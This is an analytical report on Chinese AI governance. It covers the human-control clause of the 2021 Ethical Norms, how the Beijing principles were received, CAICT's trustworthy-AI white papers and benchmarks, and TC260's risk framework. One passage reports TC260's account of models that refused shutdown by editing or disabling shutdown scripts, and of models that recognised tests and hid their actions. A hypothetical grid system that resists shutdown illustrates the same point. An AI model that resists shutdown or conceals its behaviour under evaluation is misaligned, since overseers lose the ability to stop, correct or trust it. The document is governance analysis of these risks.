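The two English translations differ on the right to halt, with CSET using "terminate" and the version in AGORA using "suspend". "Suspend" is closer to the Chinese verb, 中止, which means to break off or suspend. A different word, 终止, means to end something for good, and the two are pronounced the same way (*zhongzhi*). A hospital exercises this right when it stops using a diagnostic tool while engineers investigate a wrong result, but scrapping the tool would go further than suspending it.

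The version in AGORA is also flawed, because it translates the committee's phrase "human control" (人类控制) as "meaningful human control". That term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it usually implies that the person in charge has enough time and information to make a real judgement. An operator who approves every recommendation without reading it might still satisfy the committee's wording.

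In 2019 the same committee had treated controllability as a quality of the system that developers should "continuously improve", and had mentioned a right to choose only under privacy. The Beijing AI Principles had gone further by including a way to leave a service if something unexpected happened, and AIIA had asked that people be able to take over. The 2021 clause gives people the right to leave or halt a system "at any time", however good the system is and even if nothing has gone wrong. In article 12, the committee also added "verifiable" and "predictable" to the qualities developers should pursue, but kept the word "gradually" from 2019.

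How much these rights are worth to an individual is less certain. The clause grants them to 人类, "humans" or "humanity", and not to users. That is sensible in some cases, because nobody wants one passenger to be able to stop a driverless train between stations. But it leaves open who may press the button. The committee also assigned matching duties unevenly:

- For declining or leaving a service, article 16 tells suppliers to provide a simple way of choosing or quitting the AI mode. Article 19 asks those who use AI to respect other people's right not to.
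- For halting a system, article 17 tells suppliers only to be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in accordance with the law. No article requires a stop control for the user.

The norms give more support to a bank customer who wants to speak to a human clerk than to one who wants to stop the bank's credit-scoring system. In the second case, the bank could also cite the priority of the public interest, and the committee gave no rule for weighing that against the right to halt the system.

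The clause's final words, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"), recur character for character in Xinhua's quotations from Xi's 2026 speech and in version 3.0 of the Safety Governance Framework. This may be standard official wording by now. The link is clearer in ethics guidelines that TC260 issued in May 2026. SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), a translation by a European standards project in China, lists "Ensure Control and Trustworthiness: Control Remains with Humans" as one of nine principles. Here too, service providers should guarantee users a right to opt out, but someone other than the user controls the "emergency intervention mechanisms" that providers should set up.

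The heading 可控可信 ("controllable and trustworthy") has also entered the rules on ethics reviews. Xinmin Evening News' *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025) lists it among five points that reviewers should examine under draft measures. The government finalised the measures on a trial basis in April 2026, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

### Three systems that are only partly controllable

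Suppose a Chinese company launches a chatbot that reliably refuses every forbidden topic, and also lets anyone download its weights and retrain it. The company's own service is predictable and officials can inspect it, but a retrained copy may discuss anything, and officials may not know it exists.

Open release gives the owner of a copy more control and the government less, because the owner can switch the model off, change it and keep using it even if the company withdraws the original. TC260 partly concedes this in version 3.0, where it criticises closed models for opaque rules that outsiders cannot audit and users cannot adjust. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote open models on similar grounds, because security teams can inspect and modify them. An open model also offers buyers abroad the independence from foreign suppliers that China wants for its own chips.

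Suppose a system balances a power grid very accurately but rewrites the shutdown script whenever an engineer tries to stop it. TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused to stop when told to, and modified or disabled shutdown scripts to continue their tasks. Such a system fails the test of interruption, and with it the 2021 clause, however well it runs the grid. It might still be predictable in a narrow sense, if the engineers know that it will resist every time. Supervision would not help much, because a regulator's order to stop would have no more effect than the engineer's. Inspection results would also be doubtful, since TC260 mentions models that recognise a test and hide what they have done.

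The last example is a hospital system that reads X-rays correctly, stops when a doctor tells it to and keeps full records for the health authorities, but runs on imported chips. It satisfies the Ethical Norms, which have no rule about where hardware comes from, but fails the test that CAICT applied to chips. TC260 lists the loss of supplies as a supply-chain risk and blames "certain countries" for using technological monopolies and export controls to cut them off. The chips already in the hospital would keep working after a cut-off, but the hospital could lose access to replacements and updates. A hidden backdoor would be worse, because an outsider could interfere with the readings and the doctor would not have full control. TC260's entry on backdoors covers chips in general, not just imported ones.

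| System | Behaves predictably | People can stop it | The state can supervise it | Independent of foreign supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with downloadable weights | As released; not after retraining | Yes, each owner's copy | The company's service, but few private copies | Depends on its hardware |
| Grid system that resists shutdown | In its normal work | No | Only in part | Depends on its hardware |
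| X-ray system on imported chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A company could describe any of the three as "safe and controllable" by choosing the column that fits. The phrase becomes a usable requirement only when a drafter specifies who should be able to do what. AIIA did this with human takeover in 2019, and the expert committee partly did it in 2021.

### Whether political control passes as safety

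The term is broad enough to serve political ends. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), Alex Colville argues that Western observers wrongly assume "AI safety" means the same thing in Chinese documents as it does in the West. He points to the "AI safety" standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which list 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. A body involved in drafting the standards helped write sample test questions that treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to that unity.

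Colville also tested this by asking three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and produced stock statements about the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's suggested some programmes but added praise for official policy. The test was small, with only a couple of questions, but the answers were what one would expect if developers had trained the models to meet the standard. A regulator would consider a model that always gives the approved answer highly controllable, but this does not make the person using it any safer.

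Older texts support Colville's argument. CAICT had already counted threats to the political system among the risks of AI, and in version 1.0 of the Safety Governance Framework, TC260 mentioned "ideological security" in the same sentence as the safety of citizens' lives and property.

The best reply is that the same documents contain technical requirements with no political content. In version 1.0, TC260 asks developers to make models more robust, explain how they reach their results, repair flaws in software and hardware, and keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. Engineers elsewhere would recognise these as safety measures, and censorship achieves none of them. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss Taiwan can still invent the dose of a medicine. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models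 and loss of control over AI. Colville disputes their view but accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones.

This reply shows that Chinese concern about accidents and runaway systems is real, though one has to read the individual requirements to find it. It does not show that the technical requirements carry as much weight as the political ones. The Safety Governance Framework is voluntary, whereas Colville notes that every public chatbot must pass the CAC's filing process before launch, where political questions come first.

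## How the 2019 principles were received

Zeng Yi wanted foreigners to read the Beijing AI Principles. At the launch, he said they reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", China Daily reported. In an interview with TIME (2023), he still felt a duty to let the world know that Chinese scientists and policymakers had similar ideas.

Xue Lan, the director of the national committee, focused more on China's own industry. According to China Economic Review's *China issues AI governance principles*, he said the National Governance Principles would help coordinate AI's development with its governance. In Liu's television report, he denied that lax regulation was the reason AI was growing fast in China. He cited the principles as a sign of how much attention the government paid to the subject, though they were weak evidence because they carried no penalties.

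### Surprise abroad

MIT Technology Review called the Beijing principles "remarkably similar" to Western frameworks and thought they might signal that Beijing was willing to rethink how it used AI, according to the extract in Finadium's *MIT TR: Beijing's AI ethics move signals openness to dialogue* (2019). It quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing investor who co-chaired the World Economic Forum's AI council, as "quite optimistic" about the resemblance. Lee had an interest in the matter, since his firm had invested in the facial recognition company Megvii, according to GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019), a study from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

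Other early reactions drew on the same MIT Technology Review article, so some of the apparently widespread surprise came from a single source. The law firm CMS, in *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), quoted the article's opening sentences at length and called the willingness to discuss privacy encouraging. *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, a news item from the German trade fair Hannover Messe, also relied on the article, but added that the code was general enough for people to interpret it in quite different ways.

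TechNode rated the Beijing text above the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had adopted three days earlier, partly because the Beijing text was more detailed and mentioned superintelligence. The comparison was a little unfair, because TechNode described the OECD principles as single sentences, which is true only of their summaries. TechNode thought the Beijing drafters had probably written in good faith, but found it "hard to take them seriously" given how China was using AI. It also said that the Beijing text, like every other set of AI principles, lacked concrete technical detail.

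The idea of harmony met more resistance abroad. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) reports that Zeng, a member of a UNESCO expert group, proposed harmonious symbiosis as a core value for the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but others would not accept the word "harmony". The text that all 193 member states adopted refers instead to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Nesta found that even in China, harmony was discussed but had not played a practical role.

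### Engineers and critics in China

*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) surveyed techniques that might put such principles into effect. It was partly an insider's account, since Huang Tiejun was also BAAI's dean, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019*. The survey started from a BAAI analysis of more than twenty sets of principles, which had found five recurring themes: privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness.

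| Aim | Technique | How it works | Chinese work in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Federated learning | Institutions train a shared model without pooling their data | Open-source software from WeBank |
| Safety | Adversarial testing | Engineers alter inputs slightly to see whether the model makes mistakes | A testing platform from Zhejiang University and Alibaba |
| Safety | Formal verification | Engineers prove mathematically that a model meets a specification for every possible input | Methods from East China Normal University and others |
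| Transparency | Interpretation | Software explains how a model reached a result | A decision-tree method from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and others |
| Accountability | Provenance | Records trace data, models and decisions for later audits | A tracking system from Nanjing and Purdue universities |

Wu and colleagues judged these techniques too immature for widespread commercial use. Formal verification, for instance, could not scale to modern neural networks.

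Fairness raised a different problem, because researchers had several definitions and some were incompatible. A bank that removes gender from its loan data satisfies the definition called "fairness through unawareness". But if the women in the data have lower incomes, the bank may still approve them at a lower rate than men, and so fail a definition that requires equal approval rates. The national committee had told developers to remove bias but had not said which definition to use.

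The survey is stronger evidence that engineers had suitable tools than that the principles led them to build any. Two of the Tsinghua University papers it covers date from 2018, the year before the principles were published. None of its five themes includes harmony. Federated learning does not limit what data a government may collect.

Chinese scholars found ethical principles too abstract, though they were usually criticizing AI ethics in general. According to Arcesati, Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted work on the risks of particular applications instead of abstract prescriptions. Liu, Yang and Gao called for oversight that combined ethics, law and policy, and for enough room for people to speak publicly about AI safety. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2021), in *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, also wanted law, education and technical support alongside ethical norms.

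Zhu's review of 262 articles in leading Chinese social science journals gives a rough measure of the principles' standing among academics. Only 21 articles cited the National Governance Principles, while 40 cited the EU's ethics guidelines and 37 cited the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. More articles recommended legislation (69) than ethical principles (52), so Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars preferred binding rules. Policy was moving the same way. By January 2022, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) counted ethics principles as only one of three Chinese approaches to governing AI, alongside the CAC's rules for algorithms and CAICT's tools for testing and certification.

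Shen (2024), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *论软法的实施机制* that AI ethics norms suffer from an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字) because they are voluntary and vague and conflict with companies' commercial interests. Shen cites an inventory by the research group AlgorithmWatch, which found enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 guidelines. The inventory included all three Chinese texts of 2019.

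Shen also cites an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals answered eleven questions involving ethical decisions. Participants told to use a professional code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who never saw it. The code was American, so this is only indirect evidence about the Chinese principles. Shen still considers such norms useful because they are quicker to revise than laws.

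Shen also corrects the English-language accounts of the Joint Pledge in footnotes, noting that AIIA did publish a final version, and called for signatures on 8 August 2019. Shen does not name any signatories.

### Comparisons with the OECD and EU principles

In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues made one of the earliest scholarly comparisons of the Beijing principles with other AI guidelines. They sorted the Beijing principles, the EU's guidelines, the OECD's principles and two sets that Floridi had co-written into five categories: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explainability. Every category included at least one Beijing principle, and they called the similarity "remarkable".

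The method favoured a finding of consensus. The table's five rows came from Floridi's earlier work, and it covered only six of the fifteen Beijing principles, all from the part on research and development. It left out the more distinctive governance principles. Morley and colleagues did call the consensus "fragile", since the drafters might mean different things by the same terms, and any country could switch to a different set of principles when it suited.

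Counting headings can also make texts look more different than they are. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) compared principles from different continents with the lists of international organisations, and reported that the OECD and the G20 had no privacy principle. Neither has a heading for privacy, but the OECD mentions it in its paragraph on human-centred values, much as BAAI put it under "For Humanity".

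*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the eight National Governance Principles with the seven requirements of the EU's expert group and finds that similar terms have different meanings. The European group's concern about fairness was discrimination against individuals because of their gender, ethnicity or disability, whereas the Chinese committee also wrote about regional gaps and data monopolies. The European group wanted privacy protected from both companies and the state. Fung and Etienne read the Chinese privacy principle as restricting only companies and malicious actors, which leaves the state with full access to personal data.

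They add that Chinese citizens readily accept this access, but that is doubtful. Arcesati cites a 2019 survey in which over 70 percent of respondents were concerned about privacy violations from facial recognition, although some may have been thinking of violations by companies.

Fung and Etienne also contrast strict European duties with softer Chinese ideals. Part of their evidence is the qualifier "as much as possible" in the official English version of the fairness principle. New America's translation lacks this qualifier, so the wording in the official version may reflect the translator's choices more than Chinese ethics. The EU guidelines were also voluntary, despite their strict wording.

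### The surveillance objection

Many critics suspected that the Chinese texts were for show. Their case has four steps:

1. The drafters promised respect for privacy, dignity and freedom.
2. Chinese authorities were using AI for mass surveillance at the time, notably against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region.
3. Several of the bodies behind the texts depended on the state or sold surveillance technology.
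4. The promises were therefore insincere.

GISWatch bases its criticism on the fairness provisions of the Joint Pledge and the National Governance Principles. A camera system that singles out Uyghurs discriminates by design, whoever operates it. A defender could argue that the promises never covered the state, and if Fung and Etienne are right about the privacy principle, police surveillance does not break it. But neither BAAI nor the national committee wrote an exemption for the police, and the argument does not answer the criticism about fairness.

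The evidence of surveillance is strong. GISWatch reports that the camera maker Hikvision won contracts worth over US$290 million in Xinjiang. Another company, SenseNets, had a database of facial recognition records and identity scans for about 2.5 million people, mostly in Urumqi, a city of about 3.5 million. Arcesati adds that several video surveillance projects elsewhere in China required the ability to detect Uyghurs.

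It is less clear how much AI contributed to the repression. GISWatch cites research that found the technology was poorly integrated and the equipment decayed in Xinjiang's harsh climate. According to Arcesati, people rather than algorithms still decided whom to designate as a terrorist. These points do not excuse the authorities, since an official who orders ethnic profiling software intends ethnic profiling even if the software works badly.

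Megvii is the clearest example of the ties between drafters and surveillance. It had an executive on the ministry's committee and was a founding member of BAAI, and GISWatch lists it among the companies reported to supply surveillance operations in Xinjiang. TechNode also notes that Alibaba, a member of the alliance that endorsed the Beijing text, had brought a system with 1,100 facial recognition cameras to Shanghai.

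Such ties are a reason for suspicion, but they do not show who wrote what or why. An academic led the drafting in Beijing, and universities endorsed the result. Arcesati believes many Chinese scholars sincerely want AI to benefit humanity, and warns against treating all their work as serving the state. Companies were also involved for a good reason, since principles for developers would achieve little without developers' support. The ties may still help explain why the drafters set no specific limits on police use of AI.

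Even if the first three steps hold, they do not prove insincerity, because non-binding principles have also failed to restrain other governments, including liberal democracies, as GISWatch itself says. Chinese commentators made a similar accusation against the United States in 2019. CSET's *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives* reports that they called a Pentagon advisory board's AI principles "false ethics" because the board had not ruled out lethal AI weapons.

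This comparison defends the drafters better than it defends the Chinese government. Arcesati finds the gap between principle and practice especially wide in China, where the party sees AI as a way to strengthen its control. Victims also have little recourse. The constitution guarantees equality among ethnic groups, but GISWatch notes that individuals cannot enforce a constitutional right in court unless a civil law also provides for it.

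Arcesati offers another explanation that does not assume bad faith. Because the party puts stability first, its leaders may see no contradiction between wanting unbiased AI for the majority and using AI against people they regard as a threat. If so, the principles were sincere but limited in scope, and they did not protect the Uyghurs.

Zhu found very little discussion of government surveillance in the 262 articles by Chinese academics. Their examples of AI scandals came mostly from foreign companies, with Google at 41 and ByteDance, the most frequent Chinese company, at 8. This silence is weak evidence of approval because, as Zhu suggests, academics may have avoided domestic controversies or journals may have filtered them out. Zhu also quotes a Tsinghua law professor who wrote, in an article that was later censored, about how unwelcome critical intellectuals had become.

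Some of the drafters probably meant what they wrote, so the accusation does not hold against them as a group. It does hold against anyone who took the texts as a sign that the state would reduce surveillance.

### What similar wording can show

The overlap with foreign principles is good evidence that Chinese drafters knew the international debate and wanted to join it. Arcesati draws this conclusion from the resemblance between the national text and the EU guidelines, and the frequent citations of EU documents in Zhu's sample support it. Critics can also appeal to the shared wording. GISWatch recommends that campaigners judge Chinese agencies and companies by their own country's principles, and Arcesati wants the EU to hold Beijing to the G20's AI principles, which China endorsed and which derive from the OECD's.

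Similar wording is poor evidence of similar practice, which has to be judged from contracts, court cases and enforcement. In 2019, a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for introducing facial recognition at its entrance, and won. China was also drafting a privacy law with wide-ranging restrictions on companies, so Chinese and European practice on commercial uses of data was moving closer together. But Arcesati found that the new rules left the Chinese government almost free to collect personal data for policing, which means the phrase "respect for privacy" was accurate for commercial uses but misleading for policing.

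## Trustworthy AI in the CAICT white papers

Critics often complained that nobody could check whether a company followed the 2019 principles. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, addressed this by breaking "trustworthy AI" into properties that engineers can build into a product and test.

Wang Yuntao of CAICT explained the motive in a set of slides, *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*. Wang (2023) argued that "empty talk" about trustworthy AI was not enough and that "It's hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems!" Some scholars suspected companies of publishing principles for "moral whitewashing" and then shelving them. Wang also mentioned face recognition apps that photographed users' whole bodies without notice, which led experts to advise people to get dressed before using them.

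### The 2021 white paper

The main text is the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the online retailer JD.com. The white paper lists five properties of trustworthy AI: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibilities, and diversity and inclusiveness. Wang's slides also describe trustworthy AI as a "systematic methodology" for putting governance principles into practice, so CAICT uses the term for both the properties and the way to achieve them.

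The list itself was not new. Sheehan, writing in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), found that it matched one from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and was close to the OECD's. CAICT's contribution was to attach work for engineers and managers to each property, as Wang's slides set out:

| Property | What a company builds or does | How someone checks it |
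|---|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Lets a person take over; monitors the running system | Security and robustness tests |
| Transparent and explainable | Explains the system's purpose and functions | Assessment of interpretability |
| Data protection | Manages data risks; adds statistical noise that hides individual records | Review of how it collects, uses and stores data |
| Clear responsibilities | Keeps logs; defines rights and duties; arranges compensation | Traceability test |
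| Diverse and inclusive | Uses comprehensive data samples; offers feedback channels | Fairness test |

CAICT wanted companies to do this work from planning through daily operation, with a dedicated team and a supportive company culture. A company that sells synthetic video software, for example, would add a visible label so that viewers know the video is synthetic, and a hidden watermark so that regulators can trace its source. CAICT also wanted common standards and assessments across the industry. Together with JD Explore Academy, it recommended more legislation, commercial AI insurance and a cautious approach to AGI research.

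Some of the properties are much easier to measure than others. Wang borrowed four "rulers" from a speaker at a Shanghai conference: stability, interpretability, privacy protection and fairness. Stability means resisting malicious attacks, so a tester can attack a system and count how many attacks succeed. The Chinese security company RealAI reportedly did this with a pair of specially designed glasses that fooled the face recognition on 19 phones. Interpretability is harder to score, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a patient. Fairness is hard to measure because its definitions conflict, as Wu and colleagues had described a year before the white paper.

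### Trustworthy, safe, controllable and trusted

CAICT has not kept the terms "trustworthy," "safe" and "controllable" apart. Its AI security framework, *人工智能安全框架* (2020), made "reliable and controllable" functions a goal of AI security, along with "secure and trustworthy" data. Seven months later, the white paper treated being reliable and controllable as part of being trustworthy. The terms are easier to tell apart by what each would require of a product. A trustworthy system has properties that someone can test and demonstrate. A safe system does not cause harm, and a controllable system is one that people can direct, correct or stop. Trust describes the users, who may or may not rely on the system.

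A face-swapping app could be trustworthy and still unsafe. It might work reliably, protect its customers' data and keep good logs, but a criminal could still use it to impersonate a company's finance director. CAICT cites a 2024 deepfake fraud in Hong Kong that involved HK$200 million. Good logs might help the police after such a fraud, but they wouldn't stop the victim from sending the money.

A film recommender can be safe without being trustworthy. If nobody can explain its suggestions or say who is responsible for them, it fails two of the five properties, but a bad suggestion rarely injures anyone. A loan-scoring program that stops as soon as an employee tells it to is controllable, but it is not trustworthy if it rejects women more often than men with the same finances. Under CAICT's definition, a system that nobody can control cannot be trustworthy.

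Users' trust in an AI system may not match how trustworthy it is. Doctors may ignore an X-ray reader that has passed every test, and a lonely teenager may confide in a chatbot that hasn't passed any. CAICT's January 2026 safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, warns that chatbots can make people emotionally dependent and draw them away from real social life. The white paper's preface blurred the distinction between trust and trustworthiness by making "confidence in the use of AI" an important concern, since a company can raise confidence through better advertising as well as a better product.

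### From security goals to risk management

The security framework dates from December 2020, before the white paper, although CAICT's 2026 report refers to a 2022 edition. It is mostly about defending AI systems against attack. CAICT set six goals: lawful use, reliable and controllable functions, secure and trustworthy data, fair decisions, explainable behaviour and traceable incidents. It then described five levels of capability that a company could build up in order:

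1. Secure architecture, such as a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver in danger.
2. Passive defence, such as a filter that detects manipulated images before they reach the model.
3. Active defence, in which specialists monitor the system and respond to incidents.
4. Threat intelligence, which means collecting and using information about new attacks.
5. Counterattack, by which CAICT means tracing attackers and taking legal action.

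Each level is harder to reach than the last and returns less for the money, so a small company can sensibly stop early. According to CAICT, the technology available in 2020 supported only the first two levels. CAICT considered deliberate misuse a matter for laws and regulators, so the framework left it out and would not have covered the face-swapping fraud.

CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) gave trustworthy AI more prominence by making trustworthiness and safety one of three directions for AI, alongside innovation and engineering. CAICT's AI Governance Blue Book followed in 2024, and the 2026 report credits both it and the 2021 white paper as groundwork for its account of what governance should require of industry. CAICT's *人工智能发展报告* (2024), a survey of AI development, explains that the institute had renamed a white paper series "blue books" and would keep the same approach,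 so the new name does not indicate a higher status.

CAICT made the larger change in its 2024 report on AI risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告*, which explicitly builds on the five properties of 2021. The report covers "inherent" problems, which lie in the data, model, software or hardware, and "derived" problems, which arise when people use the system, including fraud, job losses and invasions of privacy. It sets out four steps: system governance, risk identification, risk assessment and risk response. A company that follows them has to decide which failures matter most and whether it can accept the remaining risk, whereas the white paper mainly gave it a list of good qualities to aim for.

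### A hospital triage assistant in four steps

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to ask arriving patients about their symptoms and sort them by urgency. A software company has built the assistant on another developer's model. This example and the figures below are invented, but the steps come from CAICT's 2024 report.

System governance comes before any test of the assistant. CAICT asks for a risk team with a leader, defined duties for staff, training, an emergency plan, and agreements that divide responsibility with suppliers. The hospital can measure some of this, such as the share of triage nurses who have completed the training or the time it takes to switch the assistant off in a drill. Most of it is a matter of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the contract specifies who must act if the model starts to miss strokes.

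To identify risks, the hospital examines the technology and its effects separately. It counts missing and mislabelled records in the data and checks whether elderly patients are under-represented. It measures how often the urgency rating changes when a tester describes the same chest pain in different words. It also scans the software for known security flaws. CAICT recommends a "red team" that attacks the system and a "blue team" that defends it, so the hospital records how many attacks expose patient data. To examine the effects, it compares the rates of missed emergencies for men and women.

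The hospital then assesses each risk by estimating how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In a trial on old records, the assistant sends 30 of 1,000 urgent patients to the ordinary queue. The hospital decides it can accept no more than 5, which is how many its experienced nurses miss. CAICT assigns high priority to risks far more severe than the acceptable level, medium priority to those at about that level, and low priority to those far below it. Missed emergencies are therefore a high priority, while occasionally giving the wrong opening hours for the pharmacy is a low one.

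CAICT offers four responses to a risk: avoid it, reduce it, accept it or insure against it. Insurance suits large financial losses with little effect on society, so it doesn't suit missed heart attacks. The hospital instead adds a rule that sends anyone with chest pain or trouble breathing straight to a nurse, and repeats the trial. If the assistant now misses 4 urgent patients in 1,000, the remaining risk is acceptable, and the hospital can deploy the assistant and keep monitoring it. If it still misses 12, the hospital should delay the launch or use the assistant only for minor injuries.

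This improves on telling developers to "continuously improve" controllability, because the hospital has to write down a number that the assistant could fail to meet. But the hospital also chooses the number, and CAICT, after mentioning law, industry standards and social ethics as influences on what is acceptable, advises organisations to adjust their criteria flexibly. A hospital under pressure to launch could raise its limit from 5 to 15 and pass the version that misses 12. CAICT's categories also don't make clear what priority to give a risk that is above the acceptable level, but not far above it.

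### What the 2026 report added

The framework in CAICT's 2026 report, "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵), applies management and technology to each of three stages: developing a model, deploying it in a system, and using it. The report also has more on language models, which had barely reached the public when CAICT wrote about trustworthy AI in 2021.

For example, CAICT divides hallucinations, which are false or unfounded statements that a model makes confidently, into two kinds. A factual hallucination contradicts reliable sources, as when the triage assistant invents a symptom of appendicitis. A tester can find it by checking answers against a database. The other kind, an unfaithful answer, contradicts what the user has said, as when a patient mentions that she is pregnant and the assistant treats her as though she were not. CAICT reports that medical developers try to reduce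 these errors by having the model look up vetted material before it answers, but it gives no figures on how well this works.

In this report, CAICT is also more open about what a hospital cannot do. A company that adapts someone else's model usually lacks information about its data and parameters, so it can only add filters or reference material afterwards. CAICT concedes that such measures cannot effectively prevent risks inside the model. The chest pain rule in the triage example is one of these measures, and it catches some dangerous mistakes without correcting their cause.

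CAICT also describes a more practical form of explainability in "smart" coal mines, where a scheduling model has to output its confidence and the main factors behind each decision, and a separate set of engineering rules then checks the result. An operator can notice that the model failed to account for a gas reading without understanding the whole neural network.

By then the term "trustworthy AI" had spread well beyond CAICT. TC260 devoted an appendix to it in its Safety Governance Framework, and *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) used it to describe the government's new measures on ethics review.

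### What CAICT and AIIA have tested

CAICT started its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021, three months before the white paper, and invited Chinese companies to submit products. Writing in MacroPolo, Sheehan said he expected the early tests to be crude because the concepts were still hard to define, but thought they could become an important part of AI governance.

The largest programme since then is the AI Safety Benchmark, a collection of test questions and attacks that CAICT launched through AIIA, the industry alliance, in April 2024. More than 30 organisations have taken part. CAICT's reports give the following figures:

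| Test | Size | Results in the reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Benchmark, 2024 | Over 500,000 test inputs; more than 80 templates for attacks by prompt | No scores |
| AI Safety Benchmark, 2026 report | Over 1 million test items; more than 20 attack methods; over 30 types of risk | No scores |
| Safety of models that write code | Over 15,000 items in 9 programming languages, with 13 attack methods | No scores |
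| Hallucination | Number of models and questions not given | Error rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media |

A million test items is far more than the 43,000 or so prompts that the American consortium MLCommons used in an early version of its safety benchmark. But the size of a test does not show how hard it is. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 report lists the models CAICT tested, how many there were or how each performed, so a hospital could not use these reports to choose between two models.

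The hallucination rates are the most informative result because CAICT says they apply to current models in general, so no model did well. Even these rates are hard to interpret without the questions, because an error rate of one in ten would be a nuisance for obscure historical dates but dangerous for drug doses.

A high score on the benchmark also might not mean that a model is "safe" in the ordinary sense. The categories are "bottom lines and red lines", data security and social ethics, and CAICT describes the testing as a way to help companies stay within the limits of compliance. Since those limits also cover political content, a model could earn part of its score by avoiding forbidden topics. Version 2.0, from 2025, is broader and covers content, protection against attack, applications, particular settings and frontier risks (those of the most advanced models).

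CAICT concedes that the industry has no authoritative, unified system for testing safety. Testers disagree about methods, data and measures, so results from different institutions are hard to compare. Five years after Sheehan's forecast, the tests had become much bigger, but there was still no agreement on what passing them meant.

### Who checks the tester

CAICT writes reports with the companies whose products it might test. JD.com's lab co-wrote the 2021 white paper. RealAI, Baidu, Tencent and the security company 360 helped write the 2020 framework. That framework mentions deepfake detection services from RealAI and Baidu, and credits 360 with finding 24 of 37 known flaws in a popular Google software library. The AI company SenseTime co-wrote *大模型可信赖研究报告* (2023), on the trustworthiness of large models, with CAICT, and Ant, Alibaba and Baidu were main contributors. CAICT also runs its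 benchmark through AIIA, whose members include the leading developers.

These ties do not prove that CAICT has favoured anyone, but they may affect what it is willing to publish. In the 2026 report, CAICT thanks the Postal Savings Bank of China for its help and later writes that the bank's filters have greatly reduced the risk of improper answers from the bank's customer service system. The report gives no error rate from before or after the filters were introduced, which an independent tester would need to support such a claim.

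CAICT has a reasonable case for working closely with industry. Its 2024 report argues that laws take a long time to write, while companies have the expertise to respond to new risks quickly. Developers also know where their systems fail, and testing without their input would probably miss a lot. The same problem exists outside China, where Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety tests for advanced models. CAICT did publish hallucination rates that were unflattering to all the developers, but it did not name the companies.

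CAICT's papers provide for outside checks, but not in much detail. The 2020 framework distinguishes a company's self-assessment from assessment by a third party, which may work independently or only examine doubtful points in the self-assessment. In the 2026 report, CAICT suggests that the industry could use third parties to verify what companies disclose under AIIA's safety commitments. This is a proposal for the future and doesn't show that anyone has verified the existing disclosures.

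Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 report includes rules on conflicts of interest. CAICT does not explain who pays for a test, whether a company can see the questions beforehand, or whether staff who write a report with a company may also assess its products. A tester can be competent and honest without such rules, but a hospital offered a "trustworthy" triage assistant would have to assume that the tester was.

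## How the Safety Governance Framework classifies and grades AI risks

The Safety Governance Framework gives organisations a list of risks to start from, whereas CAICT's risk method leaves each one to identify the risks in its own system. TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024, keeping the same basic procedure of naming a risk, pairing it with a technical measure, and adding a governance measure. Xinhua's notice on version 3.0 calls this sequence the framework's "core logic".

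A technical measure changes the AI system itself, for example by filtering its training data. A governance measure changes the rules and institutions around the system, for example by requiring operators to register it or by training more safety specialists.

### The method in version 1.0

In version 1.0, TC260 named 26 risks. Thirteen are "inherent" risks, which come from the technology: flawed models and algorithms, bad or leaked data, and weaknesses in the software, chips and computing centres that AI runs on. The other thirteen are "application" risks, which come from how people use AI. TC260 sorted these into harm in cyberspace, harm in the real world, harm to people's beliefs ("cognitive" risks) and ethical risks.

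A table at the end of the framework matches every risk with measures to address it. For supply chains, the risk is that another country cuts off chips, software or tools. The technical measure is to consider where components come from and to track and repair their flaws. The governance measures include using a wider range of suppliers and more open-source technology, which a company's purchasing department could act on.

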